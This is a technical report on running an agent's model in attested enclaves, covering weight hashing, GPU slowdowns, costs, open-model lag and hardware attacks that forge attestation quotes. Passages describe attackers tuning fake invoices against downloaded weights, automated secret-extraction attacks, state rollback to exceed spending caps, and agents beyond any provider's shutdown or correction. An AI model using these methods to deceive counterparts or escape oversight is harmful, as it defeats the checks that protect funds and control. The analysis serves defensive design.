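3. The deployer puts the root in the kernel command line, a short list of start-up settings that the enclave measures.
4. Whenever the model server reads a block, the operating system hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the hashes don't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.

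For 140 GB of weights, the hash tree starts with about 34 million hashes, and four more rounds of hashing reduce them to the root. The tree adds about 1/128 to the size of the files, consistent with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. Loading a model took about 80% longer with the checks, but the model ran at full speed once it was in memory.

The server can instead hash the weights as it loads them. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a server that puts this hash in the quote, either in the application-supplied field or through a register. A counterpart can trust the hash because they can read the code that computed it.

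Hashing on load can be slow. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), it took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take eight to ten minutes at every launch. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes moving the hashing to the GPU. It also warns that data can change between being checked and being used. If the server hashed the file on disk and then read it again, the host could switch files in between, so the server has to hash the copy in protected memory.

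A hash tree prevents the wrong weights from loading, whereas hashing on load lets them load and only someone who requests a quote will notice. By then the agent may already have made payments, so the wrapper should check the hash before it starts work, as it would with a rented server.

### Fixing the prompt and the settings

The measurement also has to cover the system prompt, sampling settings such as temperature, and any adapter (a small file of add-on weights). Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a settings file that lists the model's root hash and the software to run. The file's hash goes in the kernel command line. A deployer could add the system prompt and sampling settings to such a file.

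An agent that runs its own model needs no key for a model service, unlike tee_hee_he, whose settings file also held API keys. Such an agent can keep any other keys in a separate file and publish its settings.

Duddu and He also bind the prompt to each answer:

proof = Sign(Hash(system prompt, input, model, answer), nonce)

The person checking provides the nonce, a random number. The enclave gets a single hardware quote for a signing key and signs its answers with that key, which takes much less work than requesting a new quote for each answer. A supplier who disputed a payment could then check which instructions and model had led to it.

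The random seed should come from the processor's own generator, because a host that supplied the seed and knew the prompt could try different seeds on its own copy of the model until one produced an output it wanted.

### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up this much memory:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight / 8

| Bits per weight | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
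|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 8 | 70 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 4 | 35 GB | 500 GB |

The model also needs working memory, mostly for intermediate results that it keeps for every token of the prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that comes to:

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB per token

A prompt of 16,000 tokens adds about 5 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens adds about 42 GB.

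At 16 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on a single Hopper GPU. Its weights would leave only 1 GB for everything else on the 141 GB H200 that Schambach and colleagues used. At 8 bits, the model fits on an H200 with plenty of room. It also fits on an 80 GB H100, but the remaining 10 GB would limit the prompt to at most 30,000 tokens. At 4 bits, it fits easily on either GPU.

A deployer who wants the 16-bit version can use several GPUs, preferably Blackwell ones because their links are encrypted, or a CPU enclave. A CPU enclave uses the server's ordinary memory, which is often larger than GPU memory. Bodea and colleagues tested their agents on a server with 1.5 TB of memory.

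The largest open-weight models of late 2026 need far more memory. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs have about 1,440 GB of memory in total, enough for an 8-bit copy of the model but not a 16-bit one. Bodea and colleagues' server could also hold the 8-bit copy in ordinary memory, though the model would probably run slowly there.

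Measuring files this large is practical. Tinfoil packaged Kimi K2, another model with about a trillion parameters, as a 554 GB file. Building the file and its hash tree took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and the deployer has to do this only once.

Compressing a model changes its hash and may change its answers. If the deployer compresses a model, counterparts need the exact compressed file, or a recipe that reproduces it, to check the hash in the quote.

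### Systems that researchers have built

In *Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters entirely inside Intel CPU enclaves, using both SGX and TDX. For SGX, they used Gramine, which lets ordinary software run in an enclave. Gramine takes a list of files that the enclave may trust and protects stored data automatically. TDX was easier to use, but users have to protect the disk themselves, so a deployer who chose TDX would need something like the hash tree.

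The 70-billion-parameter model didn't fit in the memory of one of the server's two processors. When it ran across both, it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than people typically read. That might still be fast enough for the treasury agent, which makes at most 24 payments a day. The researchers studied model speed and did not build an agent.

Bodea and colleagues built a system called Omega that runs several agents and their model in one confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. Omega measures the model, any adapters, the agent's code and the policy that limits the agent's actions. When a task finishes, Omega signs a report that covers all of these along with the task's input and result. Measuring the model took 15.6 seconds, and Omega can reuse the measurement for later tasks. The main tests used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

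Putting everything in one enclave creates a security risk. If the model can run commands, someone could trick it into running one that might read the wallet key or alter the model in memory. Omega's design gives agents and the model separate memory and isolates both from the more privileged code that enforces the policy. However, the prototype doesn't yet use the processor's privilege levels, which are meant to enforce much of this separation.

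*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, April 2026), a design for phones and similar devices, puts the agent and the model in separate virtual machines on one Arm processor. Each virtual machine has its own measurement, the two check each other, and they communicate through memory that the device's operating system can't read. A counterpart would have to check both measurements, or read the code that one virtual machine uses to check the other.

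The isolation slowed the agents by less than 5.15% compared with ordinary programs on the same device. The device was a cheap prototype board, because no commercial chip yet supported the Arm technology. On this board, a model with 1 billion parameters took almost five minutes to answer a typical chatbot question and about eight minutes to plan a trip. The researchers expect modern phones to be much faster.

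AgenTEE also has a different aim, which is to protect the companies that supply the model and the agent from each other and from the device's software. It assumes that users trust their own devices. Each virtual machine starts from a public image, and the company then sends its model or code over the network. The launch measurement therefore doesn't cover the weights, so a counterpart would also need the server to hash them on arrival.

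### Compared with renting an attested endpoint

An agent can get similar assurance by renting an attested model server, as the previous section described, but the two arrangements leave different people with power over the agent. The table assumes that the enclaves work and that the measurements include the weights.

| Who can … | Rented attested endpoint | Model in the agent's own enclave |
|---|---|---|
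| change the model? | The endpoint's operator, if the agent accepts new releases | Nobody, or whoever controls the agent's updates |
| read the prompts? | Nobody outside the enclaves | Nobody outside the enclave |
| refuse a request? | The operator, by blocking the account | Nobody outside the enclave |
| end the service? | The operator, or the host of either enclave | The agent's host |

Tinfoil's service shows how an operator can keep some control over the model. Customers' requests go through an attested router, which checks each model server against the latest release in a public code repository. If Tinfoil publishes a new release, the router will accept it without any change to the router's own measurement, though the release will appear in a public log that nobody can rewrite. An agent that needed one fixed version would have to check the model server directly, but Tinfoil warns that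 outside networks may not be able to reach those servers.

Tinfoil can also cut a customer off. To enforce usage limits, the router sends Tinfoil the customer's API key and the name of the requested model, but not the prompt or the answer. Tinfoil could use this information to refuse an agent altogether, but not to refuse particular requests because of their content.

All of these powers disappear when the model runs in the agent's own enclave. Nobody can retire the agent's copy of the weights, and an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline would have no effect unless it reached the host. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but these refusals will change only if someone changes the model or its settings. The agent's counterparts also lose the protection against fraud that a provider's oversight can offer.

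The host can still stop the agent. The agent could keep a copy of itself on another host, but if its model needs eight GPUs, it will have fewer hosts to choose from.

The host may also be able to return the agent's stored data to an earlier state. Tinfoil's encrypted disks, for example, don't prevent someone from restoring an older copy. Suppose the treasury agent stores its daily count of transfers on such a disk. The host could wait until the agent had made all 24 of that day's transfers, restore that morning's copy and restart the machine. The wrapper would read a count of zero and allow up to $24,000 more in transfers that day, although the host still couldn't choose the recipients. This weakness exists with a remote model too.

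To detect an old copy, the agent needs a record that the host can't reset. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) describes a hash tree for data that changes. After every write, the tree computes a new root and saves it in a secure place. Omega numbers its memory entries with a trusted counter that only goes up. If the treasury's money is on a blockchain, the wrapper could also count the day's transfers there.

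### A model that nobody can change

A model without an update path stays as it was at launch. The agent can look up recent news if it has a search tool, but the model won't learn to recognise a new kind of fraud. If someone discovers a wording that makes the model approve false invoices, it will keep working. Flaws in the inference software also remain, and an attacker might use one to take over the enclave.

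An update path fixes this, but counterparts then have to trust whoever controls it. A public waiting period, as suggested earlier for model servers, would give them time to withdraw their money if they objected to the new model. But attackers could still exploit the known flaw during that period. Over a two-week delay, an accomplice who owned one of the treasury's ten approved addresses could take up to $24,000 a day, or $336,000 in total.

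A better rule might let several trusted people pause payments immediately, while still requiring a waiting period for a new model or a higher spending limit. Any of these people could stop the agent for no good reason, but the host can already do that, so the rule adds little risk.

### Studying the model offline

Anyone can download the same weights. The deployer has also published the wrapper and its settings, so an attacker can build a nearly exact copy of the agent and practise attacks on it.

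If one in 100,000 fake invoices would cause the model to pay, an attacker would need about 100,000 attempts on average against the real agent, and somebody would probably notice. With a copy of the model, the attacker can test invoices in private and send only the one that worked. The attacker can also use the weights to calculate which changes in wording make a payment more likely, which is much faster than guessing.

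A client could use the same method to exploit refusals. In the earlier arbitration example, where a refusal favoured the client, the client could test filings on a copy of the agent in advance to find one that would make the model refuse.

A closed model gives attackers fewer opportunities. They can open an account and test attacks, but they can't use the weights to compute them, and the provider may notice the attempts, close the account or correct the model.

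Duddu and He's experiments give some idea of what a tailored attack can do. Three small open-weight models answered questions about documents that contained secrets. Ordinary questions got the models to reveal a secret verbatim in at most 2% of cases. When the researchers used automated attacks to tune the questions to each model, this rose to between 57% and 100%. They then trained the models to resist such attacks, and added a second model to check each answer and a step to rewrite any answer it flagged. After that, the tuned questions succeeded in about 1% of cases, even though the attacker knew about the defences. Each check took 8.6 seconds, which would easily be fast enough for a treasury.

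These attacks extracted secrets and did not trigger payments, and larger models may resist them better. The experiments did not compare attackers who had the weights with attackers who could only query the model, so the results don't show how much having the weights helps an attacker.

An attacker's copy also lacks the agent's private memory, and the attacker can't predict the random numbers drawn in the enclave. An invoice that works on the copy may therefore fail on the real agent, especially if the agent remembers past dealings with that supplier. The deployer could make practice harder by keeping part of the prompt secret and publishing only its hash, but then counterparts couldn't read that part either. Limits in the wrapper's code are safer because they hold however well the attacker has practised.

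### Testing the exact model before relying on it

Public weights help honest counterparts as well. A supplier can download the files, run Tinfoil's tool and compare the root hash with the one in the agent's quote. If the hashes match, the supplier can run the same model with the same instructions and see how it treats their invoices. The supplier doesn't have to send the invoices to anyone or worry that a provider has recognised the test.

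If the model handles n independent test invoices without a mistake, the supplier can be 95% confident that the model's error rate on similar invoices is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 invoices. This bound doesn't apply to invoices designed to deceive the model. Friendly testers can look for such invoices with the same methods as attackers, but an attacker can succeed with a single weakness that the testers missed.

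Many counterparts can't run a 500 GB model to test it themselves. Imamura suggests that an enclave could run the tests and produce a certificate that ties the hash of the weights to the model's scores, for example on a test of resistance to planted instructions. The counterpart would compare the hash in the certificate with the hash in the agent's quote. Imamura's prototype audited a short program instead of a model, but the design also covers model weights. A developer could run many tests and show only the good results, so counterparts should decide for themselves which tests a model has to pass and ask for those.

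## What each remedy costs in speed, money and capability

Authenticated responses mainly add delay, from a few milliseconds for a signature to several seconds for a Web Proof late in a long conversation. The agent can keep using the best closed models. Confidential inference slows the GPU and, for now, nearly always means using an open-weight model. A deployer who rents a GPU for a single agent also pays for the hours when the agent sends no requests, which usually costs far more than the encryption.

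### How much confidential mode slows a GPU

Researchers measure the slowdown by comparing a model's tokens per second with confidential mode on and off. Many of them have a commercial interest in the result. Zhu, Yin and colleagues published an early test of the H100 and H200 in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), and most of that team worked for Phala, which sells attested inference. Chrapek and colleagues work at ETH Zurich, though Intel provided hardware for their study. Wang, Waqas and Smith tested a rented Google Cloud machine for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

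The figures for the newer Blackwell chips come from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and from three confidential-computing companies. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is by employees of Confidential.ai, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) is by employees of Phala, and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) is by employees of Tinfoil.

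| Who measured | GPUs | Model | Software and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 3.1 8B | Standard, one request at a time | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | Standard, one request at a time | None |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | Standard, various loads | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral 7B | 10 requests a second | 15% |
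| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3 30B | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3 8B | Standard, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, compressed | Tuned, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 229B | Tuned, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 system | Qwen3.5 397B | Tuned, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1–7.5% |
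| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Several, 26B to 35B | Standard, busy server | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6 | Standard, 1 request | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6 | Standard, 32 requests at once | 30% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the confidential speed. The table divides by the ordinary speed, as the other studies do, which gives lower figures. These are still about twice the losses that Chrapek and colleagues found on the same generation of GPU. The reason is unclear, because the two teams used different models and host processors, and the Mozilla team did not trace where the time went.

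The Blackwell results look contradictory, but most of the differences come from the software and the load.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays occur when data or commands pass between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs.

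A model generates text in steps, and each step adds one token to every answer in progress. The processor sends the GPU a series of commands for each step. Asad and Grunseid found that a command took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, needed about 185 commands per step:

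185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

An ordinary step took 4.5 milliseconds and a confidential one took 6.8, very close to this prediction. If t is the ordinary time for a step and c is the fixed extra time, the share of throughput lost is:

slowdown = c / (t + c)

With t = 4.5 milliseconds and c = 2.3 milliseconds, the loss is 34%. Steps take longer when a server handles more requests at once, because the GPU does more arithmetic in each step. If t rises to 20 milliseconds and c stays the same, the loss falls to 10%. Steps also take longer with larger models, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding of no loss for the 70-billion-parameter model.

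The formula also explains why confidential mode can slow a faster GPU by a larger percentage, since the faster chip shortens t but not c. In Yin and Wang's tests, a workload lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card, and about 26% on a B300.

Tuned software reduces c. It can record a sequence of commands once and have the GPU replay it on a single command. In Asad and Grunseid's simplified test, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long without this technique, but only 4% longer with it.

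Serving programs normally prepare the next step while the latest tokens are being copied back from the GPU. In confidential mode, the copying blocks the program until it finishes, leaving the GPU idle. This caused the 34% to 39% losses on the B200. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread so that the main program could continue, which nearly eliminated the loss on a single GPU.

Yin and Wang found a simpler fix for vLLM. They changed one setting to turn off the feature meant to overlap the two jobs, and throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The ordinary server reached 4,522, so the change recovered 57% of the loss. They had limited time on the B300 and ran most tests once, so small differences in their results may be noise.

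### Models that need several GPUs

When one model runs on several GPUs, the chips exchange partial results many times for each token, and on Blackwell they encrypt this traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10% to 18% drop in link speed, and a small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Larger batches don't remove this slowdown, because they also produce more traffic.

Using fewer GPUs reduces the loss. The MiniMax model lost about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four, and the four still delivered 94% of the eight's throughput. A deployer who pays for confidential hardware therefore has two reasons not to spread a model across more GPUs than necessary.

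Verma and Drean suspect that the delay comes from a fixed set-up time in NVIDIA's firmware, not from the encryption itself. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt these links, yet confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each exchange on Hopper, almost the same as the 10 to 15 it added on Blackwell. Confidential mode on Blackwell also disables a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their results, so the GPUs have to do this themselves.

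Agents tend to send long prompts and receive short answers, such as a single tool call, and this combination can make the slowdown worse. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so the overhead from that exchange is a larger share of the total when the answer is short. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the MiniMax model lost 14% with 256-token answers but only 1% with 2,048-token answers.

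The loss also depends on how the deployer divides the model between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran another test with 16,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, much like an agent's calls. MiniMax lost 11% when part of every layer's work was split between GPUs, which requires them to exchange data. A larger Qwen model lost 2% with a layout that avoids most of those exchanges. The models differ, so the layout may not account for the whole difference.

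### An agent with a GPU to itself

Most of these tests simulate a busy server, but an agent that runs its own model usually makes one request at a time, which is the worst case for standard software. Verma and Drean found that Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s took 118% longer per token when handling a single short request. An answer that normally takes 5 seconds would take about 11.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up single requests, is much less attractive here. A small model predicts the next several tokens and the large one checks them together, which requires more communication between the processor and the GPU. In Verma and Drean's tests, speculative decoding roughly tripled the overhead on a single GPU, to about 70%.

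With tuned software, the MiniMax model showed no measurable slowdown on a single request. The treasury agent could do without the tuning, since a few extra seconds on each of its 24 daily payments would make no difference. A trading agent that competes on speed would need the tuning.

### What a token costs on rented hardware

A deployer can work out the price of running a model from the rent, the speed and how much of the time the hardware is in use:

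dollars per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use × (1 − slowdown))

Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second.

| Share of time in use | No slowdown | 5% slowdown | 30% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.83 | $0.88 | $1.19 |
| 5% | $16.67 | $17.54 | $23.81 |

A 5% slowdown raises the price by about 5%, and a 30% slowdown raises it by less than 50%. Leaving the GPU idle 95% of the time multiplies the price by 20.

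Yin and Wang ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, on one B300 GPU. It generated 5,282 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 3,981 in confidential mode. At an assumed rent of $6 an hour, a million tokens would cost $0.32 in ordinary mode and $0.42 in confidential mode if the GPU were always busy, or $6.31 and $8.37 if it were busy 5% of the time.

Phala's *Qwen*, the model's page in the company's catalogue, lists attested access at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.27 per million output tokens. At that output price, a B300 in confidential mode would generate about $18 worth of tokens an hour. A deployer paying $6 an hour for the GPU would have to keep it busy about a third of the time to match the attested service's price, or somewhat less after counting the service's input charges.

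Even a GPU that is never switched off can be underused, because it works most efficiently on many requests at once. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis calculates costs from measured speeds and current hardware prices, without confidential mode. In its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens from these Kimi models cost $0.06 on NVIDIA's GB300 system when each user received 63 tokens per second, and $0.88 at 143 tokens per second, because the system could serve fewer people at once. These figures are for a large cloud company that owns its chips, so a small renter would pay more. On the older H200, SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.73 with about 53 requests in progress and $0.94 with about 33.

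### The treasury agent's bill

If each of the treasury's 24 daily decisions needs a 16,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, Phala's attested Qwen model would cost about nine cents a day. The model would also fit on one rented GPU in the agent's own enclave, but at $3 an hour that GPU would cost $72 a day and would probably be busy for only a few minutes of that day.

A trillion-parameter model needs about eight GPUs. At the same rent, they would cost $576 a day, or roughly $210,000 a year, which is more than 40% of a $500,000 treasury.

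The agent could rent a GPU only when it needs one. Chutes rents out dedicated confidential GPUs, charging by the second with no minimum commitment. The wrapper would run all day in a cheap CPU enclave, start a GPU enclave for each decision, check its quote and shut it down afterwards. The main drawback would then be the time it takes to load the model. In Yin and Wang's tests, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load into a confidential GPU with the default software and 8.4 seconds with their best version.

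If starting the machine, loading the model and answering took five minutes each time, 24 decisions would use two hours of GPU time and cost $6 at $3 an hour. Making all the day's decisions in one session would cost less than a dollar. Suppliers would wait a little longer for their money, and the agent would depend on finding an available GPU when it needed one.

A small model can also run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues used cloud prices to compare the cost of running Llama 2 7B in CPU enclaves and on a confidential H100. For small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, or at much smaller batches with long prompts. Intel's enclaves reduced throughput by less than about 11% on one processor. With two processors the loss was larger, and SGX became impractically slow, which limits this option to models that fit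 in one processor's memory.

Several agents could share one GPU and divide the rent, which would in effect make it an attested endpoint.

### What attested endpoints charge

List prices don't show a consistent premium for attestation. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The ordinary prices are from Parasail, an inference company, and the attested prices are from Phala's *Z.ai* page and NEAR AI's *Confidential Inference Cloud*. The NEAR AI source is a test version of the company's website, so its live prices may differ.

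| Model | Ordinary, input / output | Attested, input / output | Treasury's daily bill, ordinary / attested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $1.26 / $3.00 | $0.59 / $0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | $0.30 / $0.50 | $0.06 / $0.12 |

The attested version of GLM-5.2 is cheaper than the ordinary one, while the attested version of DeepSeek costs about twice as much as the ordinary one. The cost of encryption can't explain either difference. The differences probably have more to do with how busy each company keeps its hardware and how much profit it wants. A buyer still has to check that the attestation quote covers the weights.

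Stronger models cost more. Phala charges $3 for input and $15 for output for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which would bring the treasury's bill to $1.33 a day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) found that an open-weight model cost 30% as much as the closed Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a general index of ability. If the same ratio held between Kimi K3 and a closed model, the treasury would pay about $4.40 a day for the closed model, or $13 a day for a vote among three such models.

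These sums are tiny for an agent that can move $24,000 a day, so its deployer can ignore the token price and choose an endpoint for its trustworthiness and ability. The price does matter for an agent that reads thousands of documents an hour, but such an agent would also come closer to fully using its own GPU.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and finds when a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

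An agent with the best open-weight model is therefore roughly as capable as one with the best closed model from three months earlier. The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag on its own index, where open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. In April, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and the closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score by the previous November.

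The lag depends on the task:

- **Computer security.** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that the best open-weight model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK government estimate of four to seven months.
- **Understanding pictures and space.** Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that used photos of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
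- **Long tasks.** Mozilla used data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months. At any one time, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

For many agents this gap will hardly matter. Mozilla concluded that either kind of model can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Choosing which of ten suppliers to pay first is a short task, so the gap would probably matter little to the treasury. It would matter more to the agent that arbitrates disputes over security audits, because that agent has to understand attack code.

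Mozilla's comparison of long tasks uses the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but an agent that spends money unsupervised has to be far more reliable. None of these comparisons measures how well a model resists a fake invoice, which may matter more for the treasury than the model's general ability.

### Smaller and older models

Running the model in the agent's own enclave can widen the gap, because a deployer with one GPU can't use the largest open-weight models. The 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which would fit on one GPU, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's list in February 2026, when the best closed models scored about 156. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, in April 2025. The margins of error are several points wide, so the true lag could be quite different, but it was probably longer than the lag for the largest open-weight models.

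A fixed model also falls further behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. If a deployer locked that version into an agent that day, the agent would be 429 days behind a year later. Updates would prevent this but bring back the problem of who controls them.

The wrapper can also use a closed model as an adviser. The treasury could ask one whether an invoice looks genuine, then pass its opinion to the open-weight model in the enclave, which makes the decision. The closed model's provider would influence the agent but not control it. A persuasive false opinion might still mislead the open-weight model, and the provider would see the invoice. For difficult cases, the better advice may be worth those risks.

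### The four arrangements compared

The table assumes that the hardware works and that each attestation quote covers the software, weights and settings. The slowdowns for confidential inference are reductions in throughput, and the capability row uses the gaps measured in 2026.

| | Plain API | Authenticated response | Attested endpoint, open weights | Model in the agent's own enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
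| Slowdown | None | Milliseconds for a signature, up to about 5 seconds for a Web Proof in the tests | About 1–8% if tuned, 13–40% with standard software on Blackwell | The same if tuned, up to about half for single requests if not |
| Price | The provider's token price | The token price plus the cost of a proxy or notary | From slightly below to about twice the ordinary price | The full rent, however little the agent uses the model |
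| Capability | Best closed models | Best closed models | About three months behind | About three months behind with the largest models, perhaps ten with one GPU, and more as the model ages |
| Who can alter answers | The provider and any router | The provider | Nobody outside the enclave | Nobody outside the enclave, except through updates |

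## Who must still be trusted once the model is attested

If the wrapper and the model both run in measured enclaves, no model provider can choose the agent's answers. The agent's counterparts must still trust that the attestation quotes are genuine and that neither the model's developer nor anyone who tampered with its training planted hidden behaviour in it.

### Stealing a signing key from memory

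On Intel servers, a small enclave holds the key that signs each quote, and the enclave's data passes through memory modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts this data deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe how they exploited this in an attack disclosed in October 2025. They built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs cost under $1,000, with second-hand parts and simple soldering irons. The attack works like this:

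1. The attacker, who also controls the host's operating system, moves the enclave's data onto the memory module with the interposer.
2. The attacker requests a quote, so the enclave has to produce a signature. It picks a secret one-time number k and processes k in small pieces. Each piece selects an entry from a table in memory.
3. The attacker recognises each entry by its ciphertext, which reveals the pieces of k.
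4. The attacker calculates the private key from k and the finished signature.

The last step is simple algebra. In ECDSA, the signature method involved, a signature consists of two numbers, a and b, where b = (z + a · d) / k. Here z is a hash of the signed data, d is the private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a public constant. Anyone who learns k can solve for the key:

d = (b · k − z) / a

An attacker needs only a single signature to extract the signing key, and can then sign any measurement on any computer, without an enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, reports that the extraction took about 15 minutes. The researchers forged a quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. If the forgery were careful, the other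 party could check every field and find nothing wrong.

The researchers also attacked Dstack, the framework that tee_hee_he ran on. They ran a language-model service with no enclave protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not need to break the GPU, because a counterpart relies on the CPU's quote to know that the software checked a GPU in the same machine, and the researchers could forge that quote.

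Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers. An agent's wallet key would be a similar target. The researchers do not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

### The attacks of 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that uses $159 of parts and takes minutes to install. It makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because server enclaves don't check that data is current.

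On Intel TDX, the attacker launches their own virtual machine and drops the writes that should clear one of the page tables that determine which memory it can reach. The attacker can then replace the machine's recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the machine requests a report, Intel's software signs the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. In TDX's default mode, the researchers could also switch another customer's machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original state. The victim's attestation looked the same afterwards.

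Researchers have also found attacks on AMD's enclaves that need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the seed of a chip's attestation key from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can interfere with AMD's memory protection as it starts up, then read and change a protected machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

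| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical, older DDR4 memory | Forged quotes for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, current DDR5 memory | Forged Intel quotes, a reused NVIDIA report, keys taken from AMD virtual machines |
| Milan key extraction | May 2026 | Software only | The seed of AMD's attestation key |
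| Mior | September 2026 | Software only | Forged AMD reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical, current DDR5 memory | False measurements in genuine Intel reports |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published after the attack of the same name, repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel told the researchers that an update can't change the memory encryption on existing chips.

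Manufacturers designed server enclaves for guarded data centres, where few people can reach the memory modules. The remaining risk may be acceptable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company. It is much harder to accept for an autonomous agent, because the deployer can buy a server and run the agent at home. The deployer, whom the enclave is supposed to keep out, would then have physical access to the memory modules.

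### Why a forged quote is worse than none

Without a quote, a counterpart knows that the deployer might be controlling the agent, so the counterpart will probably limit what they risk. Suppose a lender advances $1,000 to an ordinary agent but $100,000 to an attested one. If the attested agent is actually a person with a stolen signing key, the forged quote increases the lender's possible loss a hundredfold.

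A forged quote also removes the limits that the counterpart worked out from the code, such as the treasury's daily cap and its list of approved addresses. Someone who forges the treasury's quote needn't run the published wrapper. They could create the wallet themselves, show donors the quote as proof that the key has never left the enclave, and take the whole $500,000 in one transfer.

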